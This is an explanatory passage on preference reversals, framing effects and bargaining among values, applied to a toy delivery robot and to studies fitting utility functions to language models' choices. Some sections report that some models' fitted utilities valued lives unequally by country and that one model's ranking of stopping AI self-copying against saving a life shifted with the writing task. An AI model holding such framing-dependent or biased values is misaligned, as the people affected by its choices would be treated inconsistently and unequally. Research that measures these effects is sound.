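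The tie point differs between pairs. Suppose route E is at (8, 9). A is 2 points faster than E and 5 points less safe, so they tie at a ratio of 2.5, or w = 0.71. Route M (7, 7) beats route N (6, 6) on both values, so that pair has no tie point.

| Weight on speed | A or B? | A or E? | M or N? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | A | A | M |
| 0.7 | A | E | M |
| 0.4 | B | E | M |

A change in weights reverses the preference between two options only if their tie point lies between the old weight and the new one. An agent can therefore keep most of its ranking even when its weights change a lot.

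The condition also makes the account testable. If new wording led the robot to prefer N to M, no change in non-negative weights on speed and safety could explain it. Negative weights could explain it, and some networks, such as the Differential Backpack model, have them.

A softmax robot will also sometimes seem to reverse its preferences when its weights haven't changed. With w at 0.6 in both frames, two single choices between A and B will differ 36% of the time. To detect a real reversal, an experimenter has to compare choice probabilities across frames, which takes repeated trials.

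### Choosing and pricing

The best-known human reversals come from changing how people report their preferences. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard design. People see one bet with a high chance of a moderate prize and another with a low chance of a large prize. They choose between the bets, then state what each is worth to them. Many choose the safer bet but put a higher value on the riskier one.

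In the original 1971 study by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, 73% of 173 people put a higher value on the riskier bet every time they chose the safer one. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that people were careless because nothing was at stake. But in their 1979 experiment, people who had chosen the safer bet valued the riskier one more highly 56% of the time when the bets were hypothetical, and 70% of the time when they were real.

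In 1988, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic proposed an explanation called contingent weighting, in which the weight people give each attribute depends on how they are asked to answer. In one problem, they described two road safety programmes. The first would leave 500 deaths a year and cost $55 million, and the second would leave 570 and cost $12 million. When people chose between them, 67% took the programme that saved more lives. Other people saw the same figures with one cost missing and filled in the amount that would make the programmes equally good. Only 4% of their answers implied a preference for the programme that saved more lives. On this account, choosing favours the attribute that people consider more important, while filling in a number makes them trade one attribute against the other. Stating a price in dollars similarly gives more weight to a bet's dollar prizes.

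The robot could do the same. Suppose its weight on speed is 0.6 when it chooses and 0.4 when it fills in a number. It chooses A over B, by 7.6 to 6.4. But if the dispatcher asks how safe A would have to be to match B, the robot answers 6. A's safety score is only 4, so the answer implies that the robot prefers B.

O'Donoghue and colleagues argue that a gap between choices and valuations doesn't in itself show that preferences have changed. Suppose someone chooses the safer bet 90% of the time but values it more highly only 60% of the time, because valuing is a noisier task. The person favours the safer bet in both tasks. Under the paper's basic assumptions, stable preferences require only that each person's two probabilities fall on the same side of 50%. For the robot, this means w must stay on the same side of 0.5.

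In a reanalysis of 323 earlier experiments, only 20% had results that could be statistically distinguished from stable preferences, even under the strongest assumptions used about noise and differences between people. But this test misses many real changes. With data from people who had done both choosing and valuing tasks, and assuming that tastes and noise are normally distributed, O'Donoghue and colleagues rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 groups of experiments. Choosing made people more cautious in about half of the groups, and valuing did so in the other half. So whether people choose or value does seem to affect their preferences, but a single rule about which attribute gains weight won't predict how.

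### Can a framing effect be rational?

Most decision theorists regard any framing effect as a mistake, because a new description doesn't change what the agent will get. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez disagrees. In one of his examples, Agamemnon's fleet has no wind, and he can appease the goddess Artemis only by sacrificing his daughter. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and people, and he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. But he knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter are the same act.

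In typical framing experiments, people don't notice that two descriptions are equivalent, and they tend to give up their conflicting preferences when someone points it out. Agamemnon keeps his even though he knows the descriptions are equivalent. Bermúdez argues that preferences rest on reasons, and that each frame highlights some reasons and hides others. Someone who wants to consider every reason in a complicated decision therefore has to consider the options under more than one frame. If this process is rational, he argues, so are the conflicting preferences it produces.

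One reply is that Agamemnon's preferences hold only other things being equal. Other things being equal, following Artemis's will is better than failing the fleet, but here the act is also a murder. Another reply is to count the frame as part of what the agent chooses, which removes the inconsistency but brings back the problem of deciding which redescriptions to allow. An agent can also consider every reason and still settle on one set of weights before acting. A robot can look at a route's speed and then at its safety without valuing the route differently each time.

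Bermúdez's proposal drew 27 commentaries, which he answered in *Frames and rationality* (2022). In one commentary, *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie accept his conclusion but argue for it differently. They point out that the case that framing effects are irrational assumes that the descriptions carry the same information and that the agent's preferences are complete. The first assumption fails for some well-studied frames, as they had argued in earlier work. They think the second is unreasonable, because it would require everyone to have an exact price for everything. Someone may value a mug at between $5 and $10 without a precise figure in mind, or may have conflicting values and no principle for reconciling them.

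If neither of two options outranks the other, an agent can take one in the first frame and the other in the second without making a bad choice. Suppose the robot's values require only that w be between 0.4 and 0.7. It may choose between A and B based on the wording, because their tie point lies in that range, but it may not take N when M is available. This argument covers single choices, and Sher and McKenzie note that repeated choices raise further problems. They also say that leading formal models don't explain how an agent should reconcile conflicting values, because they assume it has already done so.

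### Fitting utilities to a language model's choices

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested whether a utility function can describe a language model's preferences. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". They showed each of 23 models two outcomes at a time and asked which the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and showed each pair in both orders.

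To turn the answers into utilities, they used a model named after the psychologist L. L. Thurstone. It treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of preferring x to y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If both variances are 1 and the means differ by 1, the model prefers the better outcome 76% of the time. If the means differ by 2, it does so 92% of the time. As with softmax, the gap between two numbers determines the odds, but here some outcomes can have noisier utilities than others. A computer searches for the means and variances that best fit the observed choices, and the researchers check them against comparisons left out of the fit.

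The fit improved as models became larger. Preference cycles fell to less than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes in the largest models. Simple classifiers could also predict the fitted utilities from a model's internal activity, and were more accurate for larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the utilities were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

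Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop coherent value systems as they grow. However, finding no preference cycles in one kind of prompt doesn't show that the same utilities apply in others.

They did vary the prompt for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini by translating the questions into six other languages, adding typing errors, relabelling the options, rephrasing the questions or putting unrelated software documents before them. The utilities hardly changed. These variations don't alter the purpose of the questions, so they test only whether the models are sensitive to their form.

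The order of the options did matter in close decisions, where some models always answered "A" or always "B". The researchers took this as a sign of indifference and averaged the results from the two orders, which gave a 50–50 preference. The averaged data fitted a utility function much better, which supports their interpretation. So does Buchanan and Foster's finding that position matters most when two portfolios are about equally good. But averaging would also hide a real effect of order. If the robot's weight on speed were 0.7 when route A was listed first and 0.4 when route B was, it would take whichever route came first, and the average would make it look nearly indifferent.

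In one of their own tests, they told a model to answer as different politicians. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but those of the simulated Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The same network can therefore produce very different utilities depending on whom the prompt tells it to be.

### The same question inside a news article or a Reddit post

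In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) changed the task without telling the model to be someone else. They began the prompt by telling the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog (vlog) script. They then gave it two options and told it to write in that format before choosing A or B. A neutral version had only the question. Five models made more than 1.2 million choices in total.

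In one part of the study, the researchers asked models to choose between pairs of countries, using 15 countries and six questions. Four questions were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were factual, such as which has the higher life expectancy. For each model and question, the researchers compared the choices under every pair of tasks and found a statistically significant difference in 37% of the comparisons.

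In Llama 3.3 (70B), switching tasks produced significant differences in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%). Smaller changes did so less often. Paraphrasing the instructions produced significant differences in 3 of 30 comparisons (10%), and changing the temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are, did so in 8 of 150 (5%), about what chance would produce.

The other part used 50 outcomes, most of them similar to those used by Mazeika and colleagues. The outcomes included money, debts, human and animal lives, events such as nuclear war, and changes to AI systems. The researchers fitted a separate set of Thurstonian utilities for each task, fixing the utility of "no change" at zero.

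The broad ranking of outcomes stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between tasks. But on average across the models, 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. The exchange rate between outcomes, meaning one outcome's utility divided by another's, also changed. The researchers calculated this ratio for each pair of outcomes under each task and compared the largest value with the smallest. For the median pair, the largest was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the five models. Between two typical tasks, the ratio differed by a factor of 1.55.

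| Model | Country comparisons that differ between tasks | Outcome ranks that differ between tasks | Median change in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 15 of 60 | 12% | 1.69 times |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 22 of 60 | 17% | 2.15 times |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 21 of 60 | 29% | 2.33 times |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 of 60 | 18% | 2.49 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 60 | 33% | 3.68 times |

As in the test for softmax agents, the exchange rates would stay the same if a new task only made a model more decisive. So a real change in them rules out a single fixed utility function over the 50 outcomes, unless the task counts as part of the outcome.

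Whether a change of this size reverses a choice depends partly on the starting weight. The robot's exchange rate between speed and safety is w / (1 − w), which is 2.33 when w is 0.7. Dividing that rate by 2.47 lowers w to 0.49, just past the point where A and B tie, so the robot switches from A to B. If w starts at 0.9, the same change lowers it only to 0.78, and the robot still takes A.

Some reversals involved outcomes that matter for safety. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the vlog script and for none in the other three tasks.

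The most capable model was also the most sensitive to the task. This is compatible with the finding that larger models are more coherent, because a model can be very consistent within each task and still respond strongly to a change of task. Five models are too few to establish that sensitivity rises with capability, and Qwen3 changed more than the larger Llama 3.3 on both measures of utility.

Anthropic has reported a similar result from its tests of Claude Mythos Preview. According to Trhlik and colleagues, Anthropic wrote in the model's April 2026 system card that its preferences between pairs of options shifted substantially depending on who asked and how. That test covered only a narrow scenario about the model's welfare.

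### Loaded wording

Neutral paraphrases had little effect in these studies, but wording that favours one side can have a much larger effect. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting task whose result depends on reaching a threshold. The models chose option B in 4.3% of trials with instrumental wording and 68.8% with cooperative wording.

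These averages imply that at least 29% of the models, or 24 of the 82, switched their majority choice. At most 8.6% can have chosen B in half or more of their trials under the first wording, because a larger share would have put the average above 4.3%. At least 37.6% must have chosen it in more than half under the second. But the best vote may depend on how others will vote, and cooperative wording could make a model expect more cooperation, so the models' beliefs could have changed instead of their weights.

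Many framing experiments use options that are close to a tie, which makes reversals easy to produce. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) includes a choice between saving 100 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving 300. The expected number of lives saved is the same, so a model that ranks options only by that number would be indifferent, and even a tiny effect of the wording would determine its choice. Reversals in such problems are therefore little evidence of how far the weights moved.

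Framing also affects questions that have a right answer. *More or Less Wrong* (2025) gave models simple numerical comparisons whose correct answer was "more", "less" or "equal", and found that the wording pushed their errors in a particular direction. *FramingQA* (2026) tested open models of up to 70 billion parameters on questions about law, medicine and finance, and on simulated instructions to robots. Models with moderate average accuracy could have almost no consistency, because they answered a question correctly under one framing and wrongly under another. A change in how much a model values something is unlikely to explain a mistake in arithmetic. Whatever causes such mistakes may also affect a model's answers to questions that do involve values.

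A change of wording can also distort measurements of values. *DeFrame* (2026) found that framing substantially changes how much social bias researchers measure in a language model, so a model might pass a fairness test in one wording and fail it in another.

### Changed weights, role-play or noise?

Noise doesn't account for the country results. Paraphrasing and temperature had much smaller effects than the task, which shifted all five models in the same direction. They were more favourable to poorer countries in the vlog script, and to richer ones in the neutral version, than they were on average. The evidence that exchange rates change is weaker. Noise alone would make the largest of five estimates exceed the smallest, and Trhlik and colleagues ran their paraphrase and temperature controls only on the country questions. Exchange rates are also unstable when the utility in the denominator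 is close to zero, which may explain why the rates for 5% of outcome pairs shifted by a factor of 38 or more.

A model's values shouldn't affect its answer about which country has the higher life expectancy, so even small changes in such answers between tasks suggest that the task affects more than values. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers differed significantly between tasks in 14 of 20 comparisons on factual questions and 19 of 40 on matters of taste. The factual changes were probably small, since the average gap in rank between richer and poorer countries moved by only 0.4 places across tasks on factual questions, against 1.9 on matters of taste.

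Role-play would explain some of the odder results. When the task was a Reddit post, Claude ranked debts and a crash in the US housing market higher than it did elsewhere. It seems more likely that the model was imitating the opinions it expects to find on Reddit than that it had started to value debt. In the vlog script, the model writes words for the user to speak, so it may choose what suits the user. If so, the tasks are not pure frames, because the answer serves a different purpose in each. Choosing differently across tasks would then be no more inconsistent than what Salant and Rubinstein's matchmaker does.

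Trhlik and colleagues also ran tests in which the model answered without writing anything first. In Qwen3, the median change in exchange rates fell from a factor of 2.33 to 1.36. Llama 3.3's country choices still differed between tasks, in 41 of 60 comparisons, up from 22, partly because its answers were less noisy. So the effect doesn't require writing in the style of the task, though such writing seems to make the effect larger for exchange rates. These tests don't rule out role-play, since the prompt still told the model what it was writing. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user expected.

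The neutral prompt may not reveal what a model really prefers, because an assistant answering a bare question may also be playing a role. In the reasoning that models wrote before answering, the neutral prompt produced its own formal, hedged style, which was closer to the school essay than to the vlog or the Reddit post.

Changed weights would explain why the broad ranking holds while its details change. A cure for Alzheimer's disease is better than nuclear war on almost any value, so no plausible change in weights would reverse that preference. Consistent with this, world events were the most stable group of outcomes. Averting a death in Europe and averting one in South Asia are much closer in value, so a small change in weights could reverse their order. The task might set the weights by bringing similar past problems to mind, as Bordalo and colleagues propose. The words "Reddit post" would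 then draw attention to whatever matters in Reddit posts.

However, one weight for each group of outcomes cannot explain the results, because the order of outcomes also changed within the human-life group. For Qwen3, the correlation between two tasks' rankings of these outcomes fell as low as 0.42. If a task only made a model care more about human life, all the outcomes that save lives would rise together relative to money and animals, and their order would stay the same. Weights could explain the change in order only if the model had further values that distinguish one region from another, or averting a death from adding a year of healthy life, but with enough such values a weighted sum could fit any result.

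Researchers could test the idea by fitting a few component values to the choices made under four of the tasks, then allowing only the weights to change for the fifth. If the same component values predicted most of the new choices, changed weights would be a good description. The model might instead be guessing what Reddit's readers want. To check this, researchers could state in the prompt that nobody will read the post and that the choice will be carried out. If the model was only writing for those readers, and it believes the prompt, it should return to the preferences it shows elsewhere.

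## Are shifting weights the result of bargaining among values?

If a task or a change of wording makes a value count for more, something in the agent must set the new weight. One suggestion is that the agent's values bargain with one another and the weights reflect the deal they reach. Bargaining can produce the same choices as a weighted sum whose weights change with the options. It can also produce choices that no set of weights explains, so the two accounts can be tested against each other.

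### What a bargain requires

In bargaining theory, a branch of economics, each party has its own utility function over possible outcomes. The disagreement point is what each party gets if they reach no agreement, and no party accepts less. A bargaining solution is a rule that chooses one outcome for all the parties. To apply this to the delivery robot, suppose one part scores routes only by speed and another only by safety.

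The best-known rule is the Nash solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950. It chooses the outcome with the highest product of gains over the disagreement point. For two parties with utilities u_1 and u_2 and disagreement utilities d_1 and d_2, the product is

(u_1 − d_1) × (u_2 − d_2)

If both disagreement utilities are zero, route A (10, 4) and route B (4, 10) tie at 40.

The Nash solution doesn't need a common scale for the parties' utilities. Tripling every speed score would triple every product and leave the choice unchanged, but in a sum it would triple the weight on speed. Pivato (2007), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, explains that standard utility theory provides no way to compare different parties' units, so the scale for a plain sum has to come from outside that theory.

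The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, from 1975, measures each party's gain as a fraction of the largest gain that party could get from any outcome acceptable to the others. It selects the best outcome that gives every party the same fraction. When there are only a few options, there may be no such outcome, and a natural substitute is the option whose smallest fraction is highest.

Parties can also have unequal bargaining power. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, imagine a bargain among the moral theories that a person finds plausible. They raise each theory's gain to an exponent equal to the person's confidence in that theory, then multiply the results. Splitting a theory into two identical copies that share its bargaining power doesn't change the outcome.

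The post *respecting your local preferences* applies Nash bargaining to an agent that is two-thirds in favour of saving the world and one-third in favour of playing video games. Suppose each goal's utility is the share of time it gets. Maximizing the weighted sum then gives all the time to saving the world, because each hour spent on it adds twice as much to the sum. The Nash solution gives two-thirds of the time to saving the world and one-third to games.

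The disagreement point is harder to identify inside a single agent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out that the moral theories in their account bargain only metaphorically, so there may be no fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. They suggest several candidates, including the worst available result for each theory, the result of letting a randomly chosen theory decide, and doing nothing.

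### How a bargain produces weights

Maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains. A small change in u_i changes that sum by about the size of the change divided by (u_i − d_i). Now suppose the set of possible outcomes is convex, meaning that any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible. Give each party the weight

w_i = 1 / (u_i − d_i)

with the gain measured at the Nash solution. If some other outcome had a higher weighted sum, a small step towards it would increase the Nash product, but the product is already at its maximum. The Nash solution therefore also maximises the weighted sum with these weights. The less a party gains, the larger its weight.

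For example, suppose the robot can choose any driving style from very cautious to very fast. On a smooth road, each extra point of speed lowers safety by one point, so the best available combinations satisfy u_1 + u_2 = 10. With disagreement utilities of zero, the Nash solution is (5, 5), and the weights are equal. On gravel, each extra point of speed lowers safety by two points, so 2u_1 + u_2 = 10. The solution is then (2.5, 5), with weights of 0.4 on speed and 0.2 on safety.

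The parties, their utilities and the bargaining rule are the same on both roads. Only the amount of safety the robot gives up for each unit of speed has changed. An observer who assumed that the robot maximizes a weighted sum would still conclude that it cares twice as much about speed, relative to safety, on gravel. A robot with fixed equal weights would have given up speed altogether on gravel and chosen (0, 10).

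In *Bargaining powers, a surface of weights, and implementation of the Nash bargaining*, Matveenko credits Lloyd Shapley with introducing such weights in 1969 and asks what process could form them. In the Nash solution, the weights are calculated from the agreement rather than used to reach it. In the example of the robot's two roads, they can't even identify the agreement, because they give every point on the straight frontier the same weighted sum.

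If the disagreement point is fixed, the Nash product is a fixed utility function, because it scores each outcome the same way whatever other options are available. The weights on speed and safety can therefore change from road to road while one fixed function explains all the robot's choices. This no longer holds if the disagreement point or the bargaining rule depends on which options are available.

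### Two selves that compare ranks

De Clippel and Eliaz (2012), in *Reason-based choice*, explain the attraction and compromise effects as the result of menu-dependent bargaining between a chooser's two "selves", each with its own ranking of the options. Each self gives an option one point for every option on the menu that it ranks lower. Each option therefore has two scores, and the chooser picks the option whose lower score is highest.

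Economists call this rule fallback bargaining, after another procedure that gives the same result. The selves look for an option that both rank first. If there is none, they look for one that both rank in their top two, and so on.

When only A and B are available, each route scores 1 from one self and 0 from the other, so they tie. Adding the decoy D (9, 2) breaks the tie. A now beats two routes on speed and one on safety, so its lower score is 1. B is still the slowest route and D is the least safe, so their lower scores are 0, and the robot takes A.

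The rule also produces a compromise effect. Suppose the dispatcher adds route F at (13, 1), whose speed exceeds the old scale. A now comes second on both speed and safety, so its lower score is again 1, while B and F each come last on one measure.

A simple negotiation leads to the same choice. The selves take turns proposing a route, and rejecting a route removes it from the menu. Suppose the speed self proposes A. If the safety self rejects it, only B and F are left, and the safety self must propose next. The speed self can reject B, which leaves F, the worst route for the safety self. The safety self therefore accepts A.

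De Clippel and Eliaz prove that fallback bargaining is the only rule of its kind that meets five conditions. The rule must treat both selves alike, ignore the options' names and use only the rankings of options on the menu. The five conditions are:

- **Efficiency.** The agent never chooses an option if both selves prefer another one.
- **Attraction.** If a new option is worse, according to both selves, than some of the options previously chosen, the agent now chooses exactly those options.
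- **No better compromise.** The agent never treats two options as equally good choices if a third lies between them in both rankings.
- **Removing an alternative.** If the agent loses an option that was not its only choice, at least one of its earlier choices remains a choice.
- **Symmetry.** If removing some other option would stop one of two joint choices from being chosen, the same must be true of the other joint choice.

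The theorem implies that anyone who shows the two effects and also meets the other conditions must choose as if by fallback bargaining. It doesn't explain why anyone shows the effects, since the second and third conditions are modelled on them.

Another theorem applies when an observer sees only the agent's choices. It gives eight conditions that hold if and only if some pair of rankings would produce those choices. For example, if the agent takes one option alone from a pair, both selves must prefer it, so these preferences cannot form a cycle. The robot that preferred A to B, B to M and M to A would therefore refute the model. A further theorem shows that an observer can largely recover the two rankings, but not which ranking belongs to which self.

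The model also gives the selves equal power, so they can never settle on one of two options if they disagree about which is better. A robot with a weight of 0.7 on speed always prefers A to B, so the model would imply that A is both faster and safer. De Clippel and Eliaz note that one could drop the assumption of equal power, but their results don't cover that case.

The model also predicts attraction and compromise effects on every suitable menu, but in experiments with people these effects often shrink or reverse when the presentation changes. The model does not produce the similarity effect, in which a new option draws mostly from the option it resembles, as a blue bus takes most of its passengers from the red bus. If the dispatcher adds a near-copy of B at (4.1, 9.9), the copy falls between A and B on both measures and becomes the robot's only choice.

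### Comparing the rules

We can use the robot's routes to tell apart several rules that all rate A and B as equally good when they are the only options. The last column adds route C, a middle route at (6.5, 6.5).

| Rule | A, B and D | A, B and F | A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights inversely proportional to range | A | All three tie | A and B tie |
| Fallback bargaining | A | A | C |
| Nash, disagreement point at zero | A and B tie | A and B tie | C |
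| Nash, disagreement point at the menu's worst scores | A | A | C |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, disagreement point at zero | A and B tie | A | C |

Fallback bargaining and inverse-range weights both pick A when the decoy D is present, so D can't be used to tell a bargain from a weighted sum. Adding F can. Speed then ranges from 4 to 13 and safety from 1 to 10, and because the ranges are equal, the weights are too. With equal weights, all three routes tie at a total of 14, but fallback bargaining picks A.

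Nash bargaining with a disagreement point of zero produces neither effect, because A and B each have a product of 40 whatever else is on the menu. It produces both if the disagreement point is instead the worst score on the menu for each value. With D on the menu, that point is (4, 2), so A's product is 6 × 2 = 12, and B's is zero because B is the slowest route. With F on the menu, the point is (4, 1), and A's product is 6 × 3 = 18.

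Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think it very plausible that an option nobody would choose shouldn't affect a decision. This gives them a reason to prefer a disagreement point that ignores any option that is worse for every party than some other option. For the robot, that would remove the effect of D but not of F. Whether the Nash solution predicts an attraction effect therefore depends on the disagreement point, which is also the hardest part of an inner bargain to observe.

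The inverse-range rule is itself a bargaining solution. Pivato studies the relative utilitarian solution, which rescales each party's utility to run from 0 at the disagreement point to 1 at the best acceptable outcome, then adds the results. If the disagreement point is the menu's worst scores, this is the same as dividing each value by its range. An agent that follows this rule adds its values with shifting weights and also chooses as if they had bargained, so only some bargains can be distinguished from weighted sums.

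According to *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions coincide whenever the frontier of possible agreements is completely flat, as it is when each party can pay the other for any concession. For example, both give (2.5, 5) on the robot's gravel road. To distinguish them, an experimenter needs a curved frontier or a short menu.

### A route that no weights can favour

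Route C is the sharpest test. Like the middle route M, it can't be the clear favourite under any non-negative weights, even if they change with the menu. But its Nash product is 6.5 × 6.5 = 42.25, compared with 40 for A and 40 for B. Every bargaining rule in the table picks C except the one that adds the scores.

The test also works for softmax choice. With weights that sum to one, the robot chooses C from a menu of A, B and C at most 23% of the time. For any other non-negative weights, or a mixture of them, the earlier limit of one third applies. If a robot chose C half the time, its choices would refute all these accounts.

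Fallback bargaining would favour a much worse route in the middle, because it ignores how far apart the routes score. From a menu of A, B and N (6, 6), it picks N. The Nash solution with a disagreement point of zero doesn't pick N, because the product of N's scores is only 36.

The test needs scores for speed and safety that don't come from the choices it is meant to explain. Otherwise an observer could replace each score with its logarithm and add the logarithms with equal, fixed weights. C would then score 3.74, against 3.69 for A and B, and the same choice would look like the result of a weighted sum with diminishing returns.

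Chambers and Echenique (2014), in *On the consistency of data with bargaining theories*, compare three theories of how people divide money: the Nash solution, maximising the sum of utilities, and maximising the utility of the worst-off person. They prove that any set of divisions fits either all three theories or none, provided that the observer sees how each sum was divided but not the people's utilities, and that the disagreement point is always zero for everyone.

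The main requirement is that the amounts rise and fall together. Suppose two people first divide $10 equally and later divide $20. A split of $12 and $8 fits all three theories, but a split of $16 and $4 fits none, because one person's amount falls from $5 to $4 while the other's rises. Chambers and Echenique note that each theory would make its own predictions if the utilities were known.

Gambles that vary only one value could supply this information for the robot. Suppose safety is fixed, and the robot can either take a speed score of 7 for certain or toss a fair coin for a score of 4 or 10. If the Nash solution uses each party's expected utility, the robot is indifferent. A robot that maximises the expected sum of logarithms prefers the certain 7, because it values the coin toss the same as a certain score of about 6.3.

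The test with route C also requires that the robot can't randomise between A and B. A fair coin toss between them gives an expected 7 for speed and 7 for safety, and the Nash product of 49 is higher than C's. If the robot can choose any lottery over the routes, the set of possible expected outcomes is convex, so the Nash solution again maximises some weighted sum.

A preference for tossing a coin would be evidence of a bargain. An agent that maximises an expected weighted sum never strictly prefers a lottery to every one of its possible results, but one that follows the Nash bargaining solution can. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people compromise this way. Someone who wants to divide a donation between two causes usually won't be just as happy to toss a coin and give everything to one of them, but the Nash solution can rate the split and the coin toss as equally good.

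### How many selves?

De Clippel and Eliaz get testable predictions partly because they allow only two selves. *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models* (Ambrus and Rozen, 2015) shows that models with several selves typically have no testable implications unless something limits the number of selves. This holds even if the researcher knows exactly how the selves' preferences combine.

The result concerns rules that can combine the selves' utilities differently on different menus. A sum with fixed weights can't do this, however many selves it includes. An earlier version of the paper, *Rationalizing Choice with Multi-Self Models* (2008), measures how far a set of choices departs from rational choice by counting "mistakes". If the rule for combining utilities is unaffected by a change of scale, at most five selves per mistake are generally enough.

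As with weighted sums, we learn little from the claim that a large network's choices fit a bargain among its many values. The claim becomes informative if researchers fix the number of values in advance or identify them by other means, such as finding the parts of the network that carry them.

### Do shards negotiate?

Shard theorists disagree about how literally to take the language of bargaining. Some describe human behaviour as the result of strategic interaction among shards, which form coalitions to keep rivals from becoming active. Others describe most shards as simple learned responses that don't plan. A simple response can add to an action's score, but it can't anticipate what will happen if the shards reach no agreement.

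*A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* leans towards the strategic view. It suggests that shards may have access to one another's plans, and perhaps to commitment devices (ways of binding oneself to a later action). The post treats it as certain that people have these abilities, but suggests that existing artificial agents may be too simple for commitment devices, and leaves the question to experiment. In the discussion below the post, the author broadly agrees that shards should be reasonably farsighted and maximise expected utility. This makes the theory easier to refute, because shards could then no longer explain every possible behaviour.

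*ML Interpretation Shard Theory* offers only a tentative explanation of how coalitions could form inside a network. The early part of one circuit might also help to activate another, so that the two become active together and perhaps eventually merge. This would be mutual reinforcement without any trade between the circuits.

Critics also object that treating shards as negotiators only moves the original problem. Assuming that each shard is already a rational agent does little to explain how simple learned responses come to act like one. A theory of negotiation would need to explain how a response such as "turn towards the cheese" becomes able to predict, threaten or make concessions.

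So far, the evidence from trained agents favours addition over bargaining. In the maze network, the effects of editing the cheese and corner signals combined like separate pushes. The separate networks in Dulberg and colleagues' agent are better candidates for bargaining parties, since each has its own reward, but the agent adds up their estimates. Separate goals lead to bargaining only if the outcome depends on what each party would get without an agreement.

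An agent could reliably choose route C without any internal negotiation. A designer could reward a single network according to the product of speed and safety, and it would learn to prefer C without having a separate part for each value. The Nash solution describes which outcome is chosen, and many different processes can lead to that outcome.

Changing the disagreement point would be a more direct test. Suppose the robot must choose between A and B, and the dispatcher will impose a default route if the robot doesn't decide in time. If the default scores zero on both values, A and B tie under the Nash solution. If the default's speed score rises to 3, the products become 7 × 4 = 28 for A and 1 × 10 = 10 for B, so the Nash solution is A. A weighted sum would change only if its weights depended on the default, for instance by counting it as one more route on the menu.

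Another test combines two decisions. Suppose the robot must choose between a motorway and a lane, which matters mostly for speed, and decide whether to check its brakes, which matters mostly for safety. The table gives the combined gains and losses for speed and safety, using numbers from a moral example by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt.

| | Skip the brake check | Check the brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 10, −10 | 9, 9 |
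| Lane | −9, −9 | −10, 10 |

If the two values bargain over each decision separately, with the worst result for each as the disagreement point, the Nash solution is to toss a fair coin both times. The values rank the options in opposite orders in each decision, and the Nash solution ignores which value has more at stake. If they bargain over both decisions together, each can concede the decision where it has less at stake, so the robot takes the motorway and checks its brakes. Maximising an equally weighted sum of the two values leads to those choices whether the decisions are separate or combined.

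Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this as a drawback of bargaining as a guide to action, since there is no single correct way to divide life into decisions. It is partly why they tentatively conclude that bargaining is a worse response to moral uncertainty than at least one way of maximising an expected sum. But the difference is useful to an observer, because if a trained agent made better trade-offs when it faced two otherwise unconnected decisions together, its behaviour would be hard to explain with fixed weights.

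Parties could also trade over time. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* suggests that agents could compensate each other with weights, so one gives way now in return for more influence over their joint choices. An observer might then see a value count for more after the agent had sacrificed it. But this can also happen without an agreement, as when a neglected need gains weight in Dulberg and colleagues' agent.

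## Is adding log-probabilities a weighted sum or a bargain?

When a neural network adds influences on its logits, it multiplies probabilities. This calculation is a weighted sum if each influence's utility is the logarithm of a probability, but it ranks options as a Nash bargain would if the utility is the probability itself. Choosing between these descriptions takes separate evidence about each influence's utility.

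### Adding logits multiplies probabilities

Suppose that part i of a network, acting alone, would choose option a with probability P_i(a). If the network adds the logarithms of these probabilities, with weights w_i, and applies softmax, it chooses a with probability

P(a) = exp(sum over i of w_i × log P_i(a)) / Z = (product over i of P_i(a)^w_i) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is logarithmic pooling, a standard way to combine experts' forecasts, usually with weights that sum to one. Machine-learning researchers call a similar combination of models a product of experts.

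Any weighted sum of component values can be written as a weighted sum of log-probabilities. Softmax turns the values v_i into probabilities P_i, and log P_i(a) then differs from v_i(a) only by a constant independent of a, which cancels in the final softmax.

Linear pooling averages the probabilities instead. Lee, Kondor and Ngo point out in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) that this amounts to picking one part at random and letting it decide. The delivery robot does this when it tosses a coin to choose between speed and safety.

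Suppose the robot has a speed part and a safety part with equal weights, and chooses between route A, route B and a middle route:

| | Route A | Middle route | Route B |
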